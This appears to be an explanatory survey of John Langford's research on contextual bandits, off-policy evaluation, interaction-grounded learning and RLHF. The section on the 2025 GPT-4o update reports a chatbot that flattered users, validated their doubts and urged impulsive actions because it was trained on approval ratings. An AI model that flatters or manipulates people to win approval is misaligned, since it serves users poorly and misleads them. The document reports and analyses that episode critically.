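# John Langford on interactive learning, human feedback and machine learning's direction

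## Langford's career and the contextual bandit problem

John Langford is a machine learning researcher at Microsoft Research in New York. His main subject is interactive learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own choices. According to Microsoft Research, he earned a double bachelor's degree in physics and computer science from the California Institute of Technology in 1997 and a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University in 2002. He then worked at IBM's Watson Research Center, the Toyota Technological Institute and Yahoo!. QCon New York's *Speaker* page describes him as a founding member of Microsoft's New York laboratory, and Microsoft Research lists his post as Partner Researcher Manager. He has written the blog hunch.net since 2005, and in 2016 he was general chair of ICML, one of the field's main conferences.

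Langford's early work includes PAC-Bayes bounds, which guarantee how well a trained predictor will do on new data; Isomap, which finds the low-dimensional surface on which high-dimensional data lie; and the CAPTCHA, a test that distinguishes people from programs. With Sham Kakade, he also devised conservative policy iteration, which improves a decision rule in small steps so that no single change makes it much worse.

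### Reductions and Vowpal Wabbit

A reduction solves a new learning problem by turning it into one that existing algorithms can solve. It rewrites the data, runs an existing base algorithm on them as a black box, and translates the answer back. Langford says on his home page that such methods "can be analyzed without assumptions". The analysis shows that if the base algorithm does well on the problem it receives, the translated answer does well on the original problem. Any improvement in the base algorithm then carries over to everything built on it.

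Several of Langford's other projects are easiest to understand this way. In active learning, the learner chooses which examples a person should label, and his versions pass those examples, with weights, to an ordinary classifier. Learning to search breaks a structured output, such as a grammatical tag for every word of a sentence, into a sequence of small classification decisions. Logarithmic-time prediction arranges a huge set of possible labels in a tree of yes/no classifiers, so doubling the number of labels adds about one more yes/no decision. Langford and colleagues also turned classification under a fairness constraint into a series of weighted classification problems. Microsoft Research describes this method as a way to make any common classifier "fair" under a wide range of definitions, and Microsoft's open-source Fairlearn library includes it.

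Vowpal Wabbit, the open-source learning program that Langford created, implements reductions as a stack. To learn from logged choices when the outcomes of the alternatives are unknown, it converts the data into cost-sensitive classification, where every possible answer has its own cost. It then converts that problem into one regression per action and updates the regressions one example at a time. The program also uses feature hashing, in which a hash function maps the name of each feature (a word, say) to a slot in a fixed-size table of weights. The program therefore needs no dictionary, and its memory use stays constant as new words appear. Two features sometimes share a slot, but this does little harm if the table is large.

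### The problem, exactly

Langford's best-known subject is the contextual bandit. The name comes from the "one-armed bandit", a slot machine. Langford and Zhang, in *The Epoch-Greedy Algorithm for Contextual Multi-armed Bandits*, defined it in 2007 as follows. There is a fixed probability distribution over tuples (x, r₁, …, r_K), where x is a context and each of K actions has a reward between 0 and 1. Every round has three steps:

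1. The world draws a tuple and announces x.
2. The learner picks one action, a.
3. The learner sees the reward r_a of that action and no other.

A policy is a rule that picks an action for each context. The learner's regret after T rounds is the total reward of the best policy in a given set minus the learner's own total reward.

In supervised learning, the data show the value of every possible answer. If a photograph is labeled "dog", then "cat" and "horse" are wrong. But a news site that shows a visitor a sports story can observe only whether the visitor clicked on it, not whether they would have clicked on a politics story instead. The site therefore has to explore, which means sometimes showing a story other than the one that looks best.

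Full reinforcement learning adds another difficulty because the learner's actions change the situations it meets later, as a chess move does. In a contextual bandit problem, each context is drawn afresh, regardless of the learner's earlier actions. This is a decent approximation for a website with millions of visitors, although a visitor who gets clickbait may not come back. Langford has also worked on full reinforcement learning, with algorithms that must discover the hidden state behind rich observations such as images.

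### Judging one policy by another policy's data

Suppose a site's visitors are 500 sports fans and 500 politics fans, and it shows each visitor their favourite topic with probability 0.8. Sports stories get 80 clicks from 400 displays to sports fans and 5 clicks from 100 displays to politics fans. How many clicks would the policy "always show sports" get?

The raw click rate on sports stories, 85/500 or 0.17, is too high because the site showed sports mostly to people who like sports. The two groups' click rates are 0.2 and 0.05, so with 500 visitors in each group, the policy would get 100 + 25 = 125 clicks per thousand visitors, a rate of 0.125.

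Inverse propensity scoring recovers this figure from the log alone. The propensity is the probability with which the logging system chose the action it took, and the method divides every reward by it:

IPS(π) = (1/N) Σ r_t · 1{π(x_t) = a_t} / p_t

Here π is the policy under test, N is the number of logged events, p_t is the propensity, and the indicator 1{…} equals 1 when π agrees with the logged action and 0 otherwise. In the example the estimate is (80/0.8 + 5/0.2)/1000 = 0.125. An action with propensity p enters the log a fraction p of the time, and weighting it by 1/p corrects for this. The estimate is unbiased if the propensities are correct and the logging system gave some chance to every action that π would take. The second condition is needed because reweighting cannot recover clicks on a story that the site never showed.

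The weakness is variance. A click logged at propensity 0.01 counts as a hundred clicks, so a few lucky events can swing the result. An alternative, the direct method, fits a model of the reward and averages its predictions for the actions π would take. It has low variance, but it is only as good as the model. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, combined the two, using a technique that statisticians had developed for surveys with missing answers:

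DR(π) = (1/N) Σ [ r̂(x_t, π(x_t)) + (r_t − r̂(x_t, a_t)) · 1{π(x_t) = a_t} / p_t ]

The reward model r̂ provides a baseline, and the logged rewards correct it wherever π chooses the logged action. Dudík and colleagues showed that this estimator's bias is the average product of the reward model's error and the relative error of the propensities, so the bias is zero if either the reward model or the propensities are correct.

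Suppose the news site's reward model ignores who the visitor is and predicts 0.17 for every sports story. The direct method then returns 0.17. The doubly robust estimate starts at 0.17 and adds corrections of (80 − 68)/0.8 = 15 clicks for the sports fans and (5 − 17)/0.2 = −60 for the politics fans, which across 1,000 visitors bring it to 0.125. Now suppose the site has lost its propensities and uses 0.5 for all of them. Inverse propensity scoring gives 85/0.5/1000, which is again 0.17. A doubly robust estimate with a correct reward model still gives 0.125, because the corrections are zero. If the reward model and the propensities are both wrong, the doubly robust estimate can be wrong too.

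On nine public classification datasets with most of the labels hidden, both propensity-based estimators were unbiased, as the theory predicts, and the doubly robust one had the smaller error. The direct method, which used a linear reward model that did not fit the data, was badly biased.

### From Epoch-Greedy to "Taming the Monster"

This kind of estimation, called off-policy evaluation, also makes learning possible, because a learner that can score any policy on its own log can search for the best one. The learner must still decide how to explore. Exp4, an algorithm from 1995, already achieved regret of order √(KT ln N) against a set of N policies, but it kept a separate weight for each policy, which is computationally infeasible when the set is very large.

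Langford and Zhang's Epoch-Greedy got around the computation with a reduction. Each epoch begins with one action chosen uniformly at random. The algorithm adds the result to its exploration data, asks an ordinary learning algorithm for the policy that does best on those data, and follows that policy for a while. The stretches of following grow longer as the data accumulate. Its regret is of order T^(2/3)(K ln N)^(1/3), which is worse than Exp4's. Over a million rounds, constants aside, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000. Part of the waste is that Epoch-Greedy learns only from its random actions and discards everything it sees while following a policy. (If the best policy beats the runner-up by a fixed margin, a variant gets down to order ln T.)

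*A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) introduced LinUCB, an algorithm that improved the exploration itself. LinUCB assumes that the expected reward of an action is a linear function of the features. It uses past data to compute each action's predicted reward and the uncertainty of that prediction, then picks the action with the highest sum of the two. It therefore tries actions whose predicted reward is high or very uncertain, and wastes few rounds on actions whose reward is reliably predicted to be low. The calculation has a closed form and is fast enough for a live website, but it depends on the linear assumption.

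It took until 2011 for Langford and six colleagues to publish an algorithm that reached the optimal regret without that assumption. Their paper was so complicated that they called it "the monster paper". The algorithm needed on the order of T⁵ calls to the underlying learning algorithm, or roughly 10¹⁵ calls for a thousand rounds.

*Taming the Monster* (Agarwal, Hsu and colleagues, 2014) kept the regret, of order √(KT ln N) up to logarithmic factors, and cut the calls to about √(KT/ln N) over all T rounds, so most rounds need none. Its algorithm chooses actions by sampling from a small set of weighted policies, with weights chosen to meet two conditions. The average estimated regret of these policies must be low, so that the learner earns high rewards while it learns. The learner must also try the preferred actions of every policy in the full set often enough to limit the variance of that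 policy's estimate, though the limit is looser for policies that already look poor. It therefore evaluates policies that look good more precisely than those that look poor, whereas Epoch-Greedy explores for all of them alike.

*Bypassing the Monster* (2020) later reduced the computation further by assuming realizability, meaning that the true reward function is among those the learner can fit. This line of work is still active, and *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) continues the joke in its title.

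### What the Yahoo! data showed

Li and colleagues tested LinUCB on the Today Module, the most prominent panel of Yahoo!'s front page, where editors refreshed a pool of articles every hour. For a random subset of visitors in May 2009, the site picked the lead article uniformly at random. The researchers used one day's events to tune the algorithms and a week's events, more than 33 million, to compare them.

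The evaluator replayed the log, presenting each event to the algorithm under test. It kept the event if the algorithm chose the article the visitor had seen and skipped it otherwise. Because the logged articles were chosen at random, the kept events have the same distribution as events from a live run. The algorithms learned from one share of the traffic, and the main measure was the click rate on the rest, where the site greedily used what they had learned. The figures below are multiples of the click rate from choosing articles at random.

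| Algorithm | All the data | 1% of the data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ε-greedy, no context | 1.596 | 1.234 |
| Upper confidence bound, no context | 1.594 | 1.354 |
| ε-greedy, with context | 1.769 | 1.262 |
| LinUCB, separate model per article | 1.795 | 1.382 |
| LinUCB, some features shared across articles | 1.730 | 1.482 |

The paper's main result was that LinUCB gained 12.5% over the context-free baseline. Most of that gain came from the context. ε-greedy takes a random action with a small probability ε and the best-looking one otherwise. With plentiful data, it gained 10.8% when given a description of each visitor that had only six numbers. More sophisticated exploration helped when data were scarce. At 1% of the data, LinUCB with shared features was 20% ahead of the baseline, while ε-greedy with context and separate models was only 2% ahead. The paper won the Web Conference's Seoul Test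 of Time Award in 2023.

### How much exploration is necessary?

Bietti, Agarwal and Langford (2018), in *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off*, tested this question on a much larger collection of 525 multiclass datasets and eight of other kinds. They treated the labels as actions and revealed to the learner only the loss of the label it picked. They compared a purely greedy learner, which always takes the action with the lowest predicted loss, with four other algorithms: RegCB, a relative of LinUCB; Cover-NU, a practical version of the "Taming the Monster" algorithm; bagging, which trains several policies on resampled data and combines their votes; and ε-greedy.

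The table shows the number of datasets on which greedy won significantly, minus the number on which it lost. "Fixed" means the same settings for all 330 held-out datasets, except for the learning rate; "tuned" means the best settings for each of 530 datasets. The two codings represent success and failure as losses of −1 and 0, or of 0 and 1.

| Greedy against | Fixed, −1/0 | Fixed, 0/1 | Tuned, −1/0 | Tuned, 0/1 |
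| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RegCB | −7 | −64 | −30 | −124 |
| Cover-NU | +10 | −17 | −93 | −150 |
| Bagging | +50 | +36 | −22 | −75 |
| ε-greedy | +54 | +52 | +58 | +5 |

In the first column, greedy is a close second to RegCB, which is remarkable for a method with no deliberate exploration. Bietti and colleagues suggest that greedy still tries most actions because different actions look best in different contexts. Greedy falls well behind under the other coding and when every method gets its best settings, although it had fewer settings to tune. It beats ε-greedy in all four columns, so uniform random exploration was usually not worth doing on these data.

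The Bake-off's results for greedy may not fully carry over to a real site. Of the 525 multiclass datasets, 404 have only two actions, none drifts over time, and every action is available from the first round. A front page gets new articles every hour, and a greedy learner that initially underestimates an article may never show it. In theory, greedy can also fail arbitrarily badly, and Cover-NU clearly beats it on some of the Bake-off's datasets.

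Exploration also produces data for evaluating other policies, a benefit that a score for immediate performance leaves out. Bietti and colleagues used each algorithm's log to estimate the value of a policy that picks at random, a case where they knew the right answer. The logs of ε-greedy gave good estimates. Those of greedy, RegCB and Cover-NU gave poor ones, because they contain few or no trials of the actions that these methods rated low. A site that explores a little at random loses some clicks but gets a log on which it can test new policies later.

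### The Decision Service and after

*Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes the Decision Service, a general system built around such logs. The service runs a loop of exploring, logging, learning and deploying, with Vowpal Wabbit as the learner. An A/B test, the usual way to compare policies, must give each policy its own share of live traffic. A log with propensities can instead be used to score every policy at once, with error that grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies. The team estimated that scoring a billion policies this way would take about as much data as 21 A/B tests.

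The service chose the top story on the MSN home page by ε-greedy, with ε at 33%, and deployed a new model every five minutes. In a live test against the editors' ordering, which had beaten earlier attempts at machine learning, it raised clicks by more than 25% over two weeks in one part of the page and by 5.3% in another part with ten times the traffic. MSN made it the default for logged-in users in early 2016. At Complex, a media site with only about 35,000 events a day, the gain over the editors was above 30%. TrackRevenue, which picks landing pages for advertisements, earned 18% more revenue with the service. This last result is the clearest measure of the value of context, because the previous system was already a bandit algorithm and differed only in not using context.

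The team's experiments with deliberate mistakes explain why so few companies had managed this on their own. If editors override the system's choice and the log pairs their choice with the old propensity, the propensity is wrong. When the team introduced this error into 10% of the MSN training data, a policy looked three times as good in training as in testing. Including the chosen action among the features inflated the estimate 8.7 times. Models also became outdated quickly. A policy trained on one day's news earned 73% as many clicks as a fresh policy the next day, and 46% as many the day after.

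Microsoft also sold this kind of learning to outside developers. Azure AI Personalizer used reinforcement learning to choose among possible actions based on the context, as MSPoweruser's *Microsoft is retiring several Azure AI Services* describes. According to Microsoft's *Personalizer documentation*, the company stopped letting customers create new Personalizer resources on 20 September 2023 and scheduled the service's retirement for 1 October 2026.

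Vowpal Wabbit has lasted better. The newest version listed on releasealert.dev's *vowpal wabbit* page is 9.11.2, and the Python package supports Python 3.13, which came out in October 2024, so its maintainers were still working on it at least that recently. According to the project's *Releases* page, version 9.9.0 added a reduction for interaction-grounded learning, in which the learner never observes a reward and has to infer it from feedback.

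## Learning from people who never state a reward

A contextual bandit needs a numerical reward after every action, but people rarely give one. Someone talking to a smart speaker sighs, repeats the question or says thanks. A designer could score thanks as 1 and sighs as 0, but another user may sigh with pleasure. In *Interaction-Grounded Learning*, Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021) asked whether a system could learn to interpret such reactions as rewards from the interaction alone, without anyone labeling them. Another of their examples is a prosthetic arm that adapts to its user's control signals.

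### The setting and its ambiguity

Interaction-grounded learning (IGL) changes only the last step of the bandit problem. After the learner sees a context x and picks an action a, the world generates a reward r of 0 or 1 and some feedback y, such as a sound, an image or a brain recording. The learner sees y but never r, and its goal is still to find a policy with a high average r.

Without further assumptions nobody can solve this. Take a user who nods at right answers and frowns at wrong ones. Now imagine a mirror world where the right answers are wrong, the wrong ones are right, and the user nods at failure. Both worlds produce exactly the same contexts, actions and nods, so no amount of data separates them, and a policy that is perfect in one is useless in the other. Xie and colleagues therefore required three things:

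1. The feedback carries information about the reward.
2. Once the reward is fixed, the feedback does not depend on the context or the action.
3. Random actions rarely earn a reward.

The third condition rules out the mirror world, because random actions would usually succeed there.

The learner searches for two things at once: a policy π and a decoder ψ, which turns each piece of feedback into a guess at the reward between 0 and 1. Maximizing the decoded reward alone would fail, since a decoder that calls everything a success would win. So the method maximizes the policy's decoded reward minus that of random behavior. Under the second condition this difference factors neatly:

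V(π, ψ) − V(random, ψ) = [V(π) − V(random)] · Δψ

V(π) is the policy's true average reward, and Δψ is the decoder's average output after successes minus its average output after failures. The product is large when the policy does better than random and the decoder is right. It is also positive when the policy does worse than random and the decoder mistakes successes for failures and failures for successes. With ten actions, one of them right, the correct solution scores (1 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.9 and the reversed one scores (0 − 0.1) × (−1) = 0.1, so the learner picks the correct one. With two actions, both score 0.5, and the method cannot choose between them.

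In the experiment, the context was an image of a handwritten digit and the action was a guess at the digit. After a right guess the learner saw an image of a one, and after a wrong guess an image of a zero. From 60,000 random guesses, IGL learned a policy with 82.21% accuracy. A contextual bandit that saw the true reward reached 85.58%, and ordinary supervised learning reached 90.62%. The gap of 3.37 points between IGL and the bandit was smaller than the standard deviation of either across the 16 runs, which was more than four points, so hiding the reward made little difference to accuracy here.

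This feedback was easy to decode, since a program could have sorted the images into two groups. Xie and colleagues also proved that sorting is not enough in general. Suppose a right guess produces an image of a seven, and a wrong guess produces any other digit with equal chance. Under random guessing, all ten digits then appear equally often, and nothing in the images distinguishes the seven. But a policy that uses the context can raise the share of sevens from a tenth to nearly all, while no policy can raise the share of any other digit above a ninth. IGL uses this difference to identify the seven as the sign of a right guess.

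### Users who break the conditions

The decoder can handle a user who laughs at wrong answers if every wrong answer gets the same laugh. Random guessing produces a lot of laughter, so the decoder learns that laughter means failure. But if the user laughs only at absurd mistakes, the reaction depends on which action the learner took, not just on whether it was wrong, and the second condition fails. The learner's ordinary mistakes then get silence, which the decoder may interpret as approval.

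The problem is worse when the user is easy to please. If random actions succeed 80% of the time, the correct solution scores at most 0.2, while the reversed one can score 0.8. The learner then learns to annoy the user and counts each complaint as a success.

Users may also mean different things by the same signal. If half of them clap in approval and half clap in derision, a clap is equally likely after success and failure across the group, so Δψ is zero for any decoder that uses only the clap.

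*Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* (2022), by Xie, Saran, Langford and colleagues, lets the feedback depend on the action. In their example, a computer guesses which number a person is imagining and displays its guess. The brain signal that follows mixes the sight of the displayed number with the judgment that it is right or wrong. For each action, the algorithm looks for a prediction from the context and a decoding of the feedback that vary together, as they should if both track the hidden reward. Because random behavior is known to be mostly wrong, the algorithm can then determine which decoded value means success for that action.

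On simulated brain scans with three possible numbers, the original method stayed at chance, about 33%, while the new one reached 89% with 1% noise and 64% with 10%. On 271 classification datasets, the new method averaged 36% accuracy, against 58% for a bandit algorithm given the reward and 16% for the original method. Always giving the same answer would have scored 25%, so the original method did worse than a constant answer once its condition failed. Learning a decoder for every action takes data, and the new method did better on the 83 largest datasets, where it reached 50%.

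*Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, 2022) addresses the clapping problem. It lets users express their reactions in different ways, but assumes that each user does so consistently across all content. The method tries to guess from the feedback which item the system had shown. Suppose the system shows one of ten items at random and the user likes exactly one. A pleased reaction identifies the item shown, raising its probability from 1/10 to 1, while a bored reaction leaves nine candidates and raises the probability of each only to 1/9. When the feedback more than doubles the probability of the item shown, the method infers that the user was not indifferent.

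But strong dislike is as informative as strong liking, so the team used three reward states (satisfied, indifferent, dissatisfied) and gave the system one signal that is definitely negative, such as an angry emoji. They tested this on data from Windows Spotlight, Microsoft's image recommendation product. A version with only two states increased dislikes by about 34% over the existing system, which used a reward that engineers had built by hand. The three-state version changed clicks by +7%, likes by +3% and dislikes by +7%, all within the margin of error. It therefore tied with the hand-built reward, though Microsoft Research, in *Inferring rewards through interaction*, said it did better. A tie is still useful if it saves engineers from building the reward by hand, and the three-state version clearly beat a bandit trained on clicks alone.

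Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024) supplied the missing theory in *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward*. A tiny estimation error can flip the result of a hard threshold like "more than doubled", so they replaced the threshold with a gradual ramp. They proved regret of order T^(2/3) over T rounds, the same rate Epoch-Greedy achieves when every reward is observed.

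All of this work covers single decisions. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, February 2026) extended it to sequences of decisions with one reaction at the end. The algorithm first learns how to reach each possible final situation, then tries random actions there to learn how the user's reactions relate to reward, and finally optimizes the whole sequence. Regret grows as T^(3/4), which over a million episodes is roughly 32,000, ignoring constants, instead of the 10,000 that T^(2/3) would give. The designer must also supply the value of any dead end where all actions do equally well, such as a chatbot stuck on "I don't know", because the algorithm cannot learn it from feedback. In a test on restaurant and movie bookings, where the system had to ask a clarifying question and then book, the average reward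 reached 0.95 out of 1.

Langford co-wrote the first two IGL papers but not the later three; his Microsoft colleague Paul Mineiro co-wrote all five. Langford also helped organize a workshop on the subject at ICML in July 2023, for which Microsoft (2023) lists seven organizers. The call for papers, Bobu's *CfP to ICML2023 Workshop on Interactive Learning with Implicit Human Feedback* (2023), invited work on systems that learn from speech, eye movements, facial expressions and gestures, and aimed to bring machine learning researchers together with roboticists and cognitive scientists. Mineiro began his talk there, *Contextual Bandits without Rewards* (2023), by complaining that bandits would be used more if nobody had to specify a reward, and ended by speculating about combining IGL with active learning. ICML's published programme also includes several posters on reinforcement learning from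 human feedback (RLHF), the main method developers had begun using to train language models on people's opinions.

### RLHF as a bandit problem

In RLHF, people compare two responses to the same prompt. A reward model learns to score each response so that the probability of preferring the first is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the logistic function. A response that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance of being preferred. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write responses with high scores, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

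Training a language model with a learned reward model closely fits the contextual bandit setting. The prompt is the context, the whole response is the action and the learned score is the reward. But a news website gets feedback only on the story it showed, while the reward model can score any number of responses to one prompt. Those scores may be badly wrong for responses unlike any that people compared, so it is still hard to evaluate actions that received no feedback.

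The picture does not fit longer interactions, which are full reinforcement learning problems. In a conversation, the model's reply affects what the user writes next, and an agent's early choices determine which files or search results it sees later. A good clarifying question may produce no reward until several turns later.

In *An AI Miracle Malcontent*, a 2023 post on his blog, Langford described RLHF as inverse reinforcement learning, which discovers a reward function, followed by basic reinforcement learning. He saw that plain supervised learning struggles because there are many good ways to say something, and supervised training treats one as right and the rest as wrong. But he found it remarkable that the two-step approach is "counter to the information processing inequality", a theorem that processing data cannot add information about whatever the data describe. The reward model is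 trained only on the comparisons, so going through it should at best lose no information, and training the language model directly on the comparisons should work at least as well.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) takes up the same puzzle. It first shows that direct methods and the two-step route reach the same policy if the reward model and the language model can represent the same set of reward functions and training finds the exact optimum. Yet in practice the two-step route keeps performing better.

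Their preferred explanation is that judging is often easier than producing, as a sudoku is far easier to check than to solve. A simple judge can be learned from modest data, and reinforcement learning then needs to consider only the policies that are best according to some simple judge, a much smaller set than all policies. Learning the policy directly means finding a complicated policy from the same few comparisons. This explanation is consistent with the theorem, which limits what an ideal learner could extract from the data, because a real learner with limited data still benefits from having fewer policies to search.

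Swamy and colleagues used a summarization task to test rival explanations for the two-step route's advantage, including that it stays closer to the starting model. They found the least evidence against their own explanation, but they do not rule out that the others contribute. Their explanation also implies that the advantage should shrink on tasks where judging an output is as hard as producing one.

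### When approval is the wrong signal

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying this signal was often useful, because "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong", but acknowledging that the changes had weakened its primary reward signal. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that some testers had found the model slightly "off", but users in A/B tests liked it, and OpenAI went ahead. The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching the problem because they also relied on users'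 immediate reactions.

When a chatbot learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the hidden reward in IGL terms is whether a reply served the user well, and the rating is the feedback. Of two equally bad replies, the flattering one gets more thumbs-up, so the feedback depends on the action (the reply) even when the reward is fixed. This violates a condition of both the original IGL method and the personalized ones. The action-inclusive method allows this dependence, but it learns a separate decoder for each action, and a chatbot has more possible replies than anyone could try.

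OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The bandit picture fails here too, because the harm from a flattering answer can appear weeks after the click. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, went further and called any use of thumbs-up data risky. Thumbs-down data does seem safer, because users rarely give a thumbs-down to flattery, though they might give one to a blunt and correct answer.

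### Supervisors weaker than their students

Someone who enjoys flattery can often recognize it on reflection. Reflection helps less when the task is beyond the person's ability, and then even careful feedback will contain mistakes. In 2023 Burns and colleagues proposed studying this situation by training a strong model on a weak model's labels and testing whether the strong model outperforms the weak one. They called this weak-to-strong generalization.

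Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *EnsemW2S*, tried to improve the teacher. Langford is the eighth of nine authors on this paper, which a University of Maryland group led, so it is thin evidence of his own views. The method adapts AdaBoost, a classic algorithm that combines weak classifiers, to models that write text one token (a word or part of one) at a time:

1. Give every token in the answers to a set of easy, correctly labeled questions the same weight.
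2. Sample tokens according to their weights and train a weak model, the first "expert", on the sampled tokens only.
3. Measure the expert's weighted error, ε. Stop if it is no lower than ε₀, the error of the model before this training.
4. Give the expert a vote of α = log((1 − ε)/ε) − log((1 − ε₀)/ε₀), multiply the weight of each token it got wrong by e^α, and rescale the weights to sum to one. Then train the next expert, up to five in all.
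5. Let the experts answer hard, unlabeled questions together. For each token, add up their probability distributions in proportion to their votes, sample a token from the total, and pass it back to all of them.
6. Train the strong student on these answers, along with the easy questions.

If training lowers an expert's error from 0.6 to 0.4, the expert's vote is log 2.25, and the tokens it missed count 2.25 times as much relative to the others in the next round. The expert only has to improve on its own starting point here, whereas ordinary AdaBoost requires an error below one half, which a small model choosing among thousands of tokens may never reach.

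The usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. The floor throughout the table is a single weak expert. The weak models have 3 billion parameters and the student has 7 billion. ARC and Quartz contain factual questions, and Math-MC contains math questions.

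| Test | Single expert | Student of one expert | Student of ensemble | Ceiling | PGR, one expert | PGR, ensemble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quartz, same difficulty | 81.25 | 84.95 | 88.10 | 88.78 | 0.49 | 0.91 |
| ARC, same difficulty | 54.02 | 56.74 | 58.70 | 59.39 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Quartz, easy to hard | 80.99 | 83.29 | 85.71 | 87.50 | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| ARC, easy to hard | 43.00 | 45.39 | 46.67 | 51.19 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
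| Math-MC, easy to hard | 33.00 | 55.86 | 59.74 | 60.91 | 0.82 | 0.96 |

Agrawal and colleagues write that the last row's gain is 1.17 points, but it is 3.88 in their table. The 1.17 points are the remaining distance to the ceiling.

The ratios look more dramatic than the accuracies because the gap between floor and ceiling is often only a few points. The gains are least impressive on ARC's hard questions. A strong model trained on the easy questions alone, with no weak teacher, scored 45.42%. The single expert's labels added nothing to that score, and the ensemble's labels added 1.25 points. The ensemble itself scored 45.76%, so its student beat it by less than one point, and most of the rise in PGR on these questions came from having a better teacher.

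All these tests are multiple choice, so the experts' text only has to be closer to the right option than to the wrong ones. The method covers supervised fine-tuning, and Agrawal and colleagues leave weak supervision of reward models, which RLHF would need, to future work. They also acknowledge that their work, like the rest of this line of research, is limited by using a small model in place of a human. A small model's mistakes may differ from a person's. AdaBoost helps most when successive experts fail on different questions, but people facing a problem too hard for all of them may well miss the same thing.

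## What Langford thinks language models lack

Better feedback improves the signal that a model learns from. Langford also thinks the learner itself could be much better. He makes the case in *Headroom for AI development*, a 2025 blog post that Dylan Foster and Alex Lamb helped him create. It is an existence proof:

1. Children and animals do certain things with far less data or hardware than transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, would need.
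2. Whatever an animal does is physically possible.
3. So a learning system could do these things with far less too.

Langford gives three examples. A child learns a language from about 0.01% of the tokens that a large model reads. The Portia spider plans its hunts with a brain a million times smaller than ours. A squirrel goes back to its nuts after months of other experiences. He says he is not attacking transformers, which he expects later advances to build on.

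### Thirty-one years for a billion tokens

The first gap concerns sample efficiency, or how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Langford starts from a reader who takes in 300 words a minute. (The post has "300 words per second", but his next figure only works with minutes.) At 1.3 tokens per word, that is 6.5 tokens a second. Speech runs at about half that rate, and sleep at zero, so he settles on an average of one token per second:

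- Time to hear a billion tokens: 10⁹ seconds ≈ 31 years
- A large model's data relative to that: 10¹³ / 10⁹ = 10,000

The ten trillion tokens in the second line come from speculation about GPT-4. If anything, the estimate of the child's data is too high. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), children can acquire language from fewer than 100 million words. That is 130 million tokens, which would make the gap about 77,000-fold.

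Langford considers four objections, the first being that models might need only better text. Microsoft tried this with its Phi models, but Langford replies that the latest one still took ten trillion tokens to train and was generally weaker than GPT-4. He allows that a system that gathers its data interactively could do better.

Langford argues that evolution is unlikely to have done much of the learning in advance, because DNA can encode too little information. Humans and chimpanzees differ at about 35 million base pairs and separated roughly ten million years ago. Half of those changes occurred in the human line, and if language arose in the last million years, a tenth of that half could encode it. This leaves 1.75 million base pairs, or 3.5 million bits, about five orders of magnitude below the number of parameters in a large model. Even if he counts a billion base pairs for everything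 to do with the brain, the total is two billion bits, still about a hundred times smaller than the parameter count.

By these sums, the genome cannot store a trained language model, but it could store a much better way of learning, because a learning method can be short. For example, an image network that applies the same small filter at every position needs far fewer training pictures than one without that rule, and a programmer can write the rule in a line or two. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* suggests that evolution optimized us for learning from few examples, since a teenager learns to drive in under 100 hours, while Waymo's cars have logged millions. Langford allows that the brain's sparse wiring may help it learn.

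This objection refutes his bit count but not his conclusion. If a short program in the genome explains the child's efficiency, such a program exists, though it may be very hard to find.

The third objection is that children also see, hear and touch. Langford responds by multiplying the child's token count by a thousand, based on the saying that a picture is worth a thousand words. That gives a trillion tokens by age 31, still only a tenth of the model's count. The saying is weak support for that factor, and a factor of ten thousand would close the gap. Children born blind also learn to talk, which is better evidence that vision does not explain the difference.

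Finally, a company might not care, since it can collect more data. Langford calls this a business argument that is sometimes valid. It fails where data are scarce, as with robot demonstrations, personalization or a newly encountered language. He also says organizations have used up most natural sources of high-quality text.

### What a hundred million words can teach

Another weakness of the comparison is that a large model learns dozens of languages rather than one or two, along with programming, medicine and law. It uses many of its ten trillion tokens to learn things that no child knows.

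The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, comes closer to a like-for-like test, because its entrants train language models on at most 100 million words. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that some entries matched a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on BLiMP, a grammar test in which a model should give a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. On GLUE, which tests language understanding, every entry scored below people and the larger model. Scores on a test of world knowledge were barely above chance. The small models also could not reliably learn a task from examples in the prompt. The mechanism behind that ability seems to develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training.

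So the gap has nearly closed for choosing the grammatical sentence of a pair, but it remains wide for understanding and flexible use. Even the grammar result makes the models look closer to people than they are. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, point out that most of these models make three to ten passes over their data, while a child hears each sentence once. Ten passes over 100 million words come to a billion words of exposure. People can also judge a single sentence without comparing it to another. Bazin and colleagues conclude that models trained on realistic child-scale data generally remain below human level on syntax.

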